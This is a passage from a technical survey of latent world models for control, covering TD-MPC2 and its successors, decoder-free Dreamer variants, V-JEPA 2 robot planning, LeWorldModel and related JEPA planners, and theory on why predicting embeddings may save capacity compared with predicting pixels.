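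The lower limit on length means embeddings can't shrink to the zero vector, as they did in the one-weight example, but they can still all become the same. If the raw output is (5, 5, 5) for every observation, SimNorm always returns (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and the latent self-prediction term can reach zero. The encoder can also approach that point gradually by shrinking its raw outputs. If (2, 1, 0) is divided by 100, SimNorm returns (0.337, 0.333, 0.330), which is still a valid group but hardly depends on the observation.

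TD-MPC2 therefore relies on the stop-gradient and the reward and value terms to prevent collapse, as EfficientZero does. But in a task with rare rewards, every recorded reward may be zero at first. Until the agent finds a reward, an encoder that gives every observation the same embedding can satisfy the consistency, reward and value terms, and only the stop-gradient counteracts collapse.

### One planning step

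At each decision, TD-MPC2 goes through these steps:

1. Encode the current observation.
2. Draw 512 sequences of three actions. The policy prior proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from a bell curve centred on the previous plan, moved forward by one step.
3. Roll out each sequence with the predictor and add up its three predicted rewards and a final value estimate, all discounted, to get its score $\phi$.
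4. Keep the 64 sequences with the highest scores and give each a weight of $e^{0.5\phi}$.
5. Move the centre of the bell curve to the weighted average of these sequences, and set its width to their weighted spread, but never below 0.05.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been six rounds, or eight for actions with 20 or more numbers. Then draw the first action from the final curve, carry it out and start again.

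The method is called MPPI, for *model predictive path integral* control. It differs from the cross-entropy method mainly in weighting the remaining sequences by score. Suppose three sequences remain, with scores of 10, 9 and 8, and their first actions are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. Their weights are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the new centre is 0.49, whereas a plain average would be 0.33. The whole search makes about 9,000 predictions per decision.

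The final value estimate accounts for much of a plan's predicted return. If every step earned a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the three predicted rewards would make up 3% of the total and the value estimate the other 97%, though the three steps can still account for a larger share of the *difference* between two plans. In an experiment with TD-MPC, Hansen and colleagues ran the same planner without a value network, but with a perfect model (the simulator itself) and a horizon of ten steps. It walked and ran well but failed on tasks with rare rewards, where ten steps often contain none.

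A trained TD-MPC agent generally did worse when it skipped the search and used its policy prior directly, especially in tasks with many joints. But halving the number of search rounds after training did not reduce performance on a four-legged walking task.

### Results on single tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks from four collections, with the same settings throughout and three runs per task. Of these, 39 come from DMControl and mostly involve balancing, walking and running, and 50 come from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects. The other 15 involve more object handling and a muscle-driven hand. The researchers compared TD-MPC2 with TD-MPC, with DreamerV3, and with SAC, a standard agent that learns no world model.

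TD-MPC2 did best on average in all four collections of tasks. On the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 household objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time after 14 million steps, while the other agents failed to learn. DreamerV3, with about 20 million weights, was sometimes numerically unstable on the dog tasks and had trouble lifting and stacking objects.

These results provide little evidence about whether avoiding pixel prediction helps, because almost all the tasks give the agent joint angles, positions and speeds instead of images. In Meta-World, DreamerV3's decoder only had to reproduce the 39 numbers in each observation, and TD-MPC2's embedding was 13 times larger than the observation. On ten DMControl tasks with small camera images, TD-MPC2 performed about as well as DreamerV3.

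The TD-MPC2 ablations varied the planner, the normalisation, the loss for rewards and values, and the number of value networks. Each new design choice helped, both on three of the hardest single tasks and in training on many tasks. The clearest test of latent self-prediction itself is in the 2022 paper, which compared four versions of TD-MPC on 15 tasks with five runs each. The version with only reward and value losses did worst. Adding either reconstruction or EfficientZero's version of latent self-prediction helped, but TD-MPC's simpler squared distance gave the most consistent results. These tasks also had no images, so the model again reconstructed joint angles and speeds.

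### One model for 80 tasks

For the multitask version, Hansen and colleagues collected 545 million steps from the training of 240 single-task agents, so the data ranged from random to expert behavior. One model learned all 50 Meta-World tasks and 30 DMControl tasks from this data. Each of the model's five parts also received a learned vector of 96 numbers that identifies the task. The researchers padded shorter observations and actions with zeros.

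| Weights | Days on one GPU | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 | 70.6 |

Hansen and colleagues see no sign of saturation and say the score grows roughly with the logarithm of the model's size. The last row fits this poorly, since 6.6 times as many weights added only 2.6 points.

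Changing the planner raised the score more. The value networks sometimes give different estimates for the same plan, which suggests that the plan leads somewhere the training data didn't cover. Subtracting a small penalty for these differences raised the 19-million-weight model's score from 56.5 to 62.0 without retraining, so the planner had been choosing some plans because the model overrated them. A penalty ten times larger lowered the score to 44.1.

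The models also transfer to new tasks to some extent. After 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on one new task, a model already trained on 70 tasks did about twice as well as a model trained from scratch for the same number of steps. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) studies a harder case, in which a TD-MPC2 model must learn ten new tasks at once while keeping its skills on the original 70.

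An earlier transfer experiment suggests that TD-MPC's predictor is more task-specific than its encoder. Hansen, Wang and Su trained TD-MPC to walk and then fine-tuned it to run. Freezing the encoder made little difference, but freezing the predictor as well slowed learning substantially. The body obeys the same physics in both tasks, so a predictor that had learned only the physics should have transferred better.

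### Correct rewards from wrong embeddings

An engineer can log the reward, value and action for every plan TD-MPC2 evaluates, and might see that one plan has a value of 85 and starts by bending the left knee. But the engineer can't tell from the log whether the model predicts that the robot will be standing or falling three steps later, because that prediction is a vector of 512 numbers.

The predicted rewards and values can also be right when the predicted embedding is wrong. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward and value networks train on predicted embeddings, so they learn to compensate for the predictor's mistakes. For example, if the predictor always places a robot's hand too far to the left, the reward network can learn to correct for that error.

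Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how often this happens. They ran TD-MPC2's predictor forward on recorded actions and computed the $R^2$ between its predicted embeddings and the encoder's embeddings of what really happened. On three simple tasks, agents could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. For a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between reward and prediction accuracy at 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. (TD-MPC2 itself plans only three steps ahead, so errors at 30 steps need not hurt it.)

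The reward, value and policy networks were then removed, so the agents had to plan with the frozen predictor alone. Agents with accurate predictions did as well as before. Agents trained on images of a pendulum and a pole on a cart had an $R^2$ near zero, and their rewards dropped sharply. Those agents had evidently depended on the removed networks to make up for a poor model of the world. A high score is therefore weak evidence that TD-MPC2's predictions are accurate.

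### Successors to TD-MPC2

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems. Several successors address a mismatch between its planner and its policy. The planner chooses the actions that end up in the training data, but the value targets are computed as if the policy will choose all later actions. If the policy tends to select actions the planner rarely takes, the value networks must estimate their value from little data.

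Evers and colleagues describe two earlier remedies. TD-M(PC)² and BOOM train the policy to stay close to the actions the agent took, but those actions become outdated as the agent improves. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner and regularly plans again from old recordings. The agent never carries out these new plans, so it doesn't learn when the model has overestimated their value.

EfficientTDMPC builds on BMPC with three changes. It uses several predictors and averages their scores, so a plan can't win by exploiting one predictor's mistake. It also averages over rollout lengths,

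$$\hat Q_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat Q_h,$$

where $\hat Q_h$ counts the first $h$ predicted rewards and uses the value estimate for the rest. Finally, for tasks that can end early, it penalises uncertain plans when it replans from old recordings. It reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer steps on DMControl and HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for humanoid robots.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) uses gradients to improve the actions during the search, whereas TD-MPC2 relies on sampling. TD-MPC2 is still weak on tasks with discrete actions, such as button presses, because it samples actions from a bell curve, which only makes sense for continuous numbers. *Mixture-of-World Models* cites this weakness, along with TD-MPC2's focus on inputs other than images, to argue for its own system, which reconstructs images.

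### Dreamer without its decoder

Other researchers have removed the decoder from Dreamer, which allows a more direct comparison because most of the agent stays the same. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction loss and leaves the other parts unchanged. The new loss follows Barlow Twins, an image-learning method from 2021. It compares the model's state, passed through a small network, with the embedding of the current image. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation across a batch between entry $i$ of one and entry $j$ of the other, the loss has the form

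$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \beta\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum requires matching entries to vary together, which a constant embedding can't do. The second penalises redundant entries, much like VICReg's covariance term. The paper reports that this method is more computationally efficient and robust than reconstruction. Unlike DreamerPro, an older variant without a decoder, R2-Dreamer doesn't need altered copies of each image.

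*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a Dreamer-style agent to predict the embedding of the *next* image from the history. The agent improved on tasks that require remembering and navigating a set of rooms, and matched strong competitors on DMControl. Ablations indicate that the gain comes from predicting the next step and from the network that processes the history.

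Hauri and Zenke (2026) report in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction did worse than the original on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Their version matches Dreamer's performance by adding a JEPA-style predictor for continuous embeddings. Because none of these variants reconstructs images, people can no longer watch the rollouts as they could with the original Dreamer.

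Hansen and Wang, two of TD-MPC2's three designers, have also built a world model with a decoder. *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* describes the model, which is based on Dreamer 4 and has 50 million weights in the encoder, 50 million in the decoder and 250 million in the predictor. They trained it on 427 hours of video from 210 control tasks. The accompanying paper, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), uses the dataset to study when generated futures go wrong.

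## How do JEPA models learn from video and control robots?

SPR, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 learn from recordings that contain actions and rewards. Ordinary video contains neither, but there is far more of it. Meta's V-JEPA models learn from ordinary video by filling in hidden parts of each clip. Their training includes actions only later, in a much smaller round on robot recordings.

### Hiding part of a clip

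I-JEPA, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues introduced in 2023, works on still images. It predicts the embeddings of hidden regions from the visible ones. V-JEPA, by Adrien Bardes and colleagues, extended this to video in 2024. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, kept the same method for its successor. One training step works like this:

1. Cut a clip into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels yields 2,048 patches.
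2. Pick several rectangular blocks of the picture and delete the patches inside them, in every frame of the clip.
3. Run the encoder on the remaining patches to get one embedding for each.
4. Give the predictor these embeddings, plus a *mask token* for each deleted patch. This is a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The predictor returns an embedding for each deleted patch.
5. Run the target encoder, an EMA copy, on the complete clip, and compare its embeddings of the deleted patches with the predicted ones.

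With $x$ for the visible patches, $y$ for the complete clip and $m$ for the mask tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{V-JEPA}} = \big\lVert P(m, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}[\bar E(y)] \big\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, the L1 distance, adds up absolute differences. Only the hidden patches count. The target encoder $\bar E$ averages roughly the last 1,300 versions of the encoder.

Because $\bar E$ receives the whole clip, the target for a patch of someone's hand can include what the hand is doing, which the patch alone might not reveal. Deleting each block from every frame stops the predictor from copying the answer from a neighbouring frame. But it means V-JEPA mostly learns to fill in missing areas rather than to predict later frames from earlier ones.

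When several outcomes are possible, squared error trains the predictor to output their average, as with the teetering block, while the L1 distance trains it to output the median of each number in the embedding. If the block falls left 70% of the time, the best prediction under L1 is the embedding of a block lying on the left, not a blend of left and right. With three or more outcomes, the medians may still form an embedding that matches no real situation.

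### A million hours of video

V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is mainly a larger version of V-JEPA. Assran and colleagues started from a V-JEPA encoder with 300 million weights and made four changes. They measured the effect by training small classifiers on the frozen embeddings for six image and video tasks:

- Using 22 million videos and images instead of 2 million raised average accuracy by 1.0 point.
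- Enlarging the encoder to 1 billion weights added 1.5 points.
- Training for 252,000 steps instead of 90,000 added 0.8.
- Longer clips and sharper images added another 0.7, for a final average of 88.2%.

Training on long, high-resolution clips from the start would have taken about 60 GPU-years. Using them only for the last 12,000 steps cut that by a factor of 8.4.

The training data total more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. To filter out low-quality clips, the researchers kept YouTube scenes that resembled those in four smaller datasets. Several of the tests also come from these datasets, so the filtering favours videos like those in the tests, although the researchers excluded the test videos themselves.

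V-JEPA 2 is strongest at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips in which people handle objects, it reached 77.3% accuracy. InternVideo2, a video encoder that learned mainly from video paired with text, reached 69.7%, and DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, reached 50.7%. On ImageNet photographs, V-JEPA 2 reached 85.1%, behind the best image encoder's 88.0%. When V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 both had 600 million weights, the new data and training helped with appearance more than with motion. V-JEPA 2 gained almost four points on ImageNet but did no better on Something-Something (74.0% versus 74.3%).

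Assran and colleagues also tested whether V-JEPA 2's embeddings could be used to predict a person's next action in kitchen videos. Given a video that stops one second before the action, a classifier on the embeddings included the correct action among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system reached 27.6%. Most of V-JEPA 2's accuracy came from the encoder. Adding the predictor's embedding of the future frame helped slightly, and using that embedding alone gave much worse results. The researchers conclude that success on this test depends mostly on understanding the present scene, so the result is weak evidence of how well the predictor forecasts.

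V-JEPA 2.1 followed in March 2026. Lorenzo Mur-Labadia and colleagues designed it to produce *dense features*, meaning embeddings that describe each patch well individually. A classifier that names the action in a clip can combine information from all the patches, but a robot reaching for a cup needs embeddings that show where the cup is.

### Adding actions

To make V-JEPA 2 useful for planning, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They trained it on about 23,000 recordings, or just under 62 hours, from Droid, a collection in which people remotely operate a Franka Panda robot arm over a table. They included failed attempts and used no rewards or task descriptions.

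Each training clip has 16 frames over four seconds. The encoder processes every frame separately and turns it into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. The embedding of a frame therefore has about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 in the frame itself.

The predictor also receives the gripper's state $s_k$, which consists of seven numbers: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The action $a_k$ is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The loss has two parts:

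$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\rVert_1}_{\text{teacher forcing}} + \underbrace{\lVert P(a_{1:2};\, s_1, z_1) - z_3\rVert_1}_{\text{two-step rollout}}$$

In *teacher forcing*, the predictor always works from embeddings of real frames, even if its previous prediction was wrong. This isn't possible when planning several steps ahead, because the later frames don't exist yet. The rollout term therefore trains the predictor to continue from its own first prediction, so that it learns to handle its errors. The embeddings can't collapse during this training because the encoder is frozen.

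Planning uses the cross-entropy method and a photograph $o_g$ of the goal, as in the block example, but the cost is an L1 distance:

$$J(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_1, z_1) - E(o_g)\rVert_1.$$

Each search runs for ten rounds of 800 samples and keeps the ten best from each. In the robot trials $T$ was 1, so the planner looked only one movement ahead, and each movement covered at most about 13 cm. After each movement, the robot took a new picture and planned again. Choosing a movement took 16 seconds on one GPU, compared with four minutes for the same planner with the video generator Cosmos.

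### Trials in two labs

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training, on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs actions directly. Octo's designers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid with goal images. Each table entry gives successes out of ten trials, first in Lab 1 and then in Lab 2.

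| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Grasp a cup | 2, 1 | 7, 6 |
| Grasp a box | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Move while holding a cup | 2, 1 | 9, 6 |
| Move while holding a box | 7, 7 | 8, 7 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 2, 1 | 8, 8 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 1, 1 | 8, 5 |

V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 16 of 20 cup placements, compared with Octo's three, a difference too large to be chance. The two models did practically equally well at moving the box. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only five of 20 when grasping was the whole task. The extra goal photographs in the longer task may have helped, or the starting positions may have been easier.

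Those photographs help the planner a lot. For picking and placing, the researchers gave it three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner aimed for the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. At 16 seconds per step, that is almost five minutes of planning. With only the final image, a one-step planner might not reach for the object first, because reaching for it may not make the scene look more like the goal. Planning further ahead could solve this in principle, but errors build up over longer rollouts and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

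V-JEPA 2-AC also has to infer from the image which way "left" is, because it isn't given the camera's position, and the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. They also moved the arm at random with the camera at different angles and compared the real movements with those the model inferred. The inferred directions were rotated from the real ones, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle. In the reaching tests, the arm still got to within 4 cm of its goal because the planner could correct its course with each new image. The researchers say a short calibration could remove most of the rotation, but they didn't use one in the trials.

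People would rather tell a robot what to do than photograph the result in advance. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) adds written instructions to a predictor that uses the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Its trial protocol is also stricter, with 20 trials planned for each task and planner, and a person who judges success from the video without knowing which planner was in control.

### LeWorldModel and its rivals

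V-JEPA 2-AC has about 1.3 billion weights in all. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has 15 million and trains on a single GPU in a few hours, without earlier training on video. Its encoder has 5 million weights and its predictor has 10 million. Maes and colleagues trained both together, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. Each frame becomes one vector of 192 numbers. The predictor usually receives the last three vectors and the actions, and each prediction covers five actions.

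The comparison models are PLDM and DINO-WM, both discussed above under collapse. All three models use the cross-entropy method to plan towards a goal image. That image comes from 25 actions later in a recording, so the goal is always reachable.

LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it predicts a single vector per frame, while DINO-WM predicts a grid of them. On Push-T, it succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It also beat both on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in a 3D simulation, perhaps because DINOv2 had already learned from a huge variety of photographs. But when Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation for planning, LeWorldModel was well ahead on the cube task too. It did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM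 on Two-Room, the simple task mentioned earlier.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) independently found the same two weaknesses. At one computing budget, DINO-WM scored 100% in Two-Room and LeWorldModel scored 87.8%. On the cube task, they scored 73.4% and 67.6%, respectively.

LeWorldModel's lead on Push-T depends on details that have little to do with the embedding. Its training randomly switches off 10% of the predictor's units at each step, a standard technique called dropout. Without dropout, its success rate fell from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's. When Maes and colleagues replaced the planner, which used the cross-entropy method, with a common gradient-based one, the lead shrank to four points, with LeWorldModel at 84% and PLDM at 80%.

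In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found another way the planner can make a good model look bad. Planners usually score a plan by its final predicted embedding. If the robot carries out only the first part of each plan before planning again, it never reaches the step that was scored. Each new plan can put off the important move until its last step, so the robot may never make it. Scoring the part the robot will carry out fixed the problem on Push-T and Two-Room. But the problem doesn't explain the original Two-Room result, because Maes and colleagues had the agent carry out each plan in full.

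### Which choices make planning work?

Such details make it hard to tell which part of a JEPA deserves credit for a good result. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared the design choices systematically. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, summarise the best combination as follows:

- The encoder is a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It did better than both DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.
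- Actions enter the predictor by rescaling and shifting its internal values at each layer, as in LeWorldModel.
- The predictor encodes positions relative to one another (a method called RoPE).
- Training on rollouts, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, is an optional addition.

Surprisingly, the image encoder DINOv3 beat V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 has better dense features, a weakness of V-JEPA 2 that V-JEPA 2.1 was meant to address. The result may also reflect how planners use V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so it doesn't use the encoder's main strength, recognising motion across frames.

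It's unclear how far such findings carry over to new tasks. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that researchers usually test planning with JEPAs on just three simulated tasks: Push-T and two kinds of maze.

### A test on driving

Zhu and colleagues, at New York University and AMI Labs, applied the method to driving. They trained JEPAs on ten hours of video from a car's front camera, with the car's change in position and direction as the action. For each test scene, the planner received 256 possible paths for the next four seconds. It rolled out each one and picked the path whose final embedding was closest to the embedding of the real camera image from four seconds later.

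On 100 scenes, with the goal about 20 metres away on average, the models differed mainly in speed and accuracy:

| Model | Planning time per scene | Final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 s | 12.4 m |
| DINO-WM | 91.8 s | 3.9 m |
| Terver and colleagues' design | 101.0 s | 4.0 m |
| AD-E2E-JEPA | 0.8 s | 4.2 m |

AD-E2E-JEPA gets its speed from a small trainable network that compresses DINOv3's output to a sixteenth as many patches and a quarter as many numbers per patch. Since this network could collapse, the researchers trained it with both a stop-gradient and SIGReg. LeWorldModel may have done poorly partly because they trained it on batches of only eight clips, which gave SIGReg very few embeddings to compare with a Gaussian.

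With rollout training and 70 hours of video, AD-E2E-JEPA ended up 4.0 metres from the goal on average across all 12,146 test scenes. With 8,192 candidate paths instead of 256, the distance fell to 2.8 metres, but planning took 18 seconds, far too long for a moving car.

This is more a test of the world model than a way to drive, because a real car has no photograph of where it will be in four seconds. The cost function also measures only the distance to the goal embedding, with no separate term for collisions or leaving the road. The model trained on 70 hours scored 67.3 out of 100 for driving quality with the benchmark's main safety checks included, and 84.1 when Zhu and colleagues left them out. WA-JEPA, which learns partly by imitating human drivers, scores 91.7 with the checks included.

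### Updating the model while it runs

All these world models stay fixed after training, so a planner can keep making the same mistake in an unfamiliar setting. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction errors to update the model while the robot works. After the robot carries out the first part of a plan, the program compares the predicted embedding with the real one, makes one small training update, and plans again. The update uses only the five most recent observations and changes only a few layers, so it adds no more than 0.03 seconds to each planning step.

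The update helps more in unfamiliar settings. In mazes with new layouts, success rose from 49% to 55% with the standard update, which changes the predictor's last layer, and to 71% when the first layer was changed instead. In a familiar maze, success hardly changed. The gain was largest with little training data. The success rate of a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one block shape rose from 28% to 61%, higher than that of a fixed model trained on 16 times as much data. The update helped less when a block changed colour, probably because the model used colour to tell the movable block from the fixed marker.

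After these updates, the model that controls the robot is no longer exactly the one its designers tested. But *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) describes how the program restores the original weights after each task.

### Learning which actions to try

LeWAM addresses a different weakness, the planner's search for actions. The cross-entropy method starts this search with random actions, and in a task such as hanging up a tool, almost all of them are useless. LeWAM starts with actions from a learned generator instead. Balestriero and three colleagues fitted the generator, encoder and predictor into a model of about 17 million weights.

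The generator learns by *flow matching*. Training mixes a recorded sequence of actions $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + sA, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and teaches the network to estimate the direction from noise to actions, $A - \epsilon$. To produce new actions, the program starts from pure noise and follows the estimated direction in small steps. Different noise leads to different actions. If a robot can leave a room by either of two doors, some samples go through one and some through the other, whereas a network trained to give a single best guess might average the two and head for the wall between them.

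To plan, LeWAM samples many action sequences, uses the predictor to predict the embeddings each would lead to, and improves each sequence by gradient descent on the distance to the goal embedding. The robot carries out the first five actions of the best plan and then plans again. Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. The gap was widest on Transport, at 83.3% versus 2.8%.

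Most of LeWAM's success seems to come from its generator, whose actions succeeded 86.7% of the time on four tasks without planning. Planning added 14.7 points on Push-T.

The researchers also tested LeWAM on a physical robot, running 30 trials of each of three tasks. They compared it with Diffusion Policy, which learns to imitate recorded actions, and with $\pi_{0.5}$, a much larger model that also takes language as input.

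| Method | Pick and place | Push-T | Stack tape | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 35 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 14 | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 32 |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 30 |

The totals are too close to rank the methods with confidence. LeWAM's own small encoder did about as well as V-JEPA 2.1, so pretraining on a huge amount of video gave little advantage here. The robot had no goal image and did no planning in these trials. It carried out the generator's actions, and the predictor was used only during training, so the trials don't test whether LeWAM's predictions are good enough to plan with on a real robot. DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel had been tested for control only in simulation, so V-JEPA 2-AC is the only model in this group that has planned on a physical arm.

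## Does predicting embeddings save capacity in principle?

Supporters of embedding prediction say it wastes less of a model's limited capacity than pixel prediction does. Theory supports this when the irrelevant parts of an image are large and change unpredictably. When those parts are fixed or change slowly, as is often true of backgrounds, the model can fill its embedding with them and leave out the objects that matter.

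The argument, as Yann LeCun makes it, has four premises:

1. Images contain a lot of detail that no model can predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on nearby trees.
2. A pixel loss counts the errors in all of this detail. In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) writes that "Generative Models must predict every detail of the world".
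3. A model's capacity is finite.
4. A model that can leave detail out will therefore learn more about what matters.

"Capacity" could mean how many numbers are in the embedding, how many weights are in the networks, or how much data and computing time training needs. A model can save one of these without saving the others. V-JEPA 2-AC's embeddings contain more numbers than the frames, so any saving would have to be in weights, data or computing time.

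The fourth premise is the weakest because a model that can omit details may omit ones it should keep. In its announcement of I-JEPA, Meta AI says only that unnecessary pixel-level details are "potentially eliminated".

### An embedding with one number

Suppose the camera above the robot's table records three things that change independently: the block's position (the *signal*), the movement of a branch outside the window (the *sway*), and the flickering of a faulty lamp (the *flicker*). The variance of each measures how much it changes the pixels. The embedding holds one number, all the networks are linear, and training data is unlimited.

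An autoencoder, which reconstructs the current frame from the embedding, does best by keeping the component with the largest variance $\sigma^2$. A next-frame pixel predictor does best by keeping the component with the largest $\rho^2\sigma^2$, the variance it explains in the next frame, where $\rho$ is the component's correlation from one frame to the next. If a rule against collapse fixes the embedding's variance at 1, a latent predictor's error is $1-\rho^2$, as in the one-weight encoder, and does not depend on $\sigma^2$.

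| Component | Variance | Correlation between steps | Variance explained in current frame | Variance explained in next frame | Latent prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | **0.19** |
| Sway | 25 | 0.5 | 25 | **6.25** | 0.75 |
| Flicker | 100 | 0 | **100** | 0 | 1 |

With a one-number embedding, the autoencoder keeps the flicker, the pixel predictor keeps the sway, and only the latent predictor keeps the block. (A mixture of components never does better than the best single one.) To include the block, the autoencoder needs three numbers, the pixel predictor two, and the latent predictor one, so predicting embeddings does save capacity in this case.

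The example also shows that the second premise needs correcting. Flicker adds 100 to the pixel predictor's error, but it uses no capacity in the embedding because no embedding can reduce that error. The sway does use capacity, because it is partly predictable. Dreamer's reconstruction term is closer to the autoencoder's, because Dreamer's state already contains information from the image that the decoder redraws. However, Dreamer's KL term penalises unpredictable information.

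The saving disappears if the scene also includes a faint patch of sunlight that moves slowly across the table, with a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The sunlight's latent prediction error is 0.02, so the latent predictor keeps the sunlight and drops the block. The pixel predictor still keeps the sway first and then the block, because the sunlight explains less than 0.01 of the next frame's variance. Both models now need two numbers to include the block.

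A nonlinear encoder can make this worse. If the sunlight's position follows a bell curve, the best feature of degree $n$ in that position has a correlation of $0.99^n$ from step to step, which is above the block's 0.9 up to the tenth degree. If the only requirement is that the embedding's entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the best encoder uses its first ten numbers for the sunlight.

### Large variations and useful ones

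In real photographs, too, the largest variations are often not the most useful. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most pixel variance. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. The classifiers reached 45% accuracy on images that kept only the highest-variance directions, with 90% of the variance, and 55% on images that kept only the lowest-variance directions, with 20% of the variance.

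They also asked when the best embedding for reconstruction is also the best for classification. For linear networks with an embedding of $K$ numbers, this happens only if the $K$ strongest patterns of variation across the images are also the $K$ strongest across the labels. For images without backgrounds, the match was close even when the embedding was a fifth of the image's size. For TinyImagenet, the match improved only in proportion to the embedding's size.

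Autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first and the useful low-variance ones exponentially more slowly, which may explain why reconstruction methods need such long training.

A large enough embedding can hold both the detail needed to reconstruct an image and the features useful for classifying it. When Balestriero and LeCun added a classification loss to an autoencoder, its embeddings became much better for classification and its reconstructions got no worse. A pixel loss therefore allows an encoder to learn useful features but does little to encourage it. Hiding parts of the image during training can help, whereas adding Gaussian noise provably makes no difference in the linear case. These results are about classifying still images, so they don't directly show what a world model with actions will learn.

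### Weak and strong nuisance

Researchers call variation that doesn't matter for the task *nuisance*. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out when linear models learn to ignore nuisance. In its setting, important components and nuisance lie in separate directions, and training uses randomly altered copies of each image. A reconstruction model recovers the original image from an altered copy. A joint-embedding model gives two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings, with a constraint that prevents collapse.

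The result depends on how strongly the alterations disturb the nuisance. Take an important component with variance 1, to which the alterations add noise of variance 1, and a nuisance with variance $v$, to which they add noise of variance $\alpha^2 v$. With unlimited data and one number in the embedding, each model keeps the component with the higher score:

| Model | Score of the important component | Score of the nuisance |
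|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $1/2$ | $v/(1+\alpha^2)$ |
| Joint embedding | $1/2$ | $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ |

The joint-embedding model keeps the important component if $\alpha$ is above 1, however strong the nuisance is. The reconstruction model keeps it only if $\alpha^2 > 2v-1$. When the nuisance is weak ($v = 0.25$), this holds even if the alterations leave the nuisance unchanged. When the nuisance is strong ($v = 100$), $\alpha$ must be above about 14. The two models have the same requirement at $v = 1$, where the nuisance is as strong as the important component.

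In theory, then, reconstruction works better when nuisance is weak, and joint embedding works better when it is strong. If the alterations don't disturb the nuisance enough, more data helps neither method, though it would help a model trained on labels. Van Assel and colleagues argue that nuisance in real data is usually strong. In their tests on corrupted photographs, a reconstruction model lost more accuracy than two joint-embedding models.

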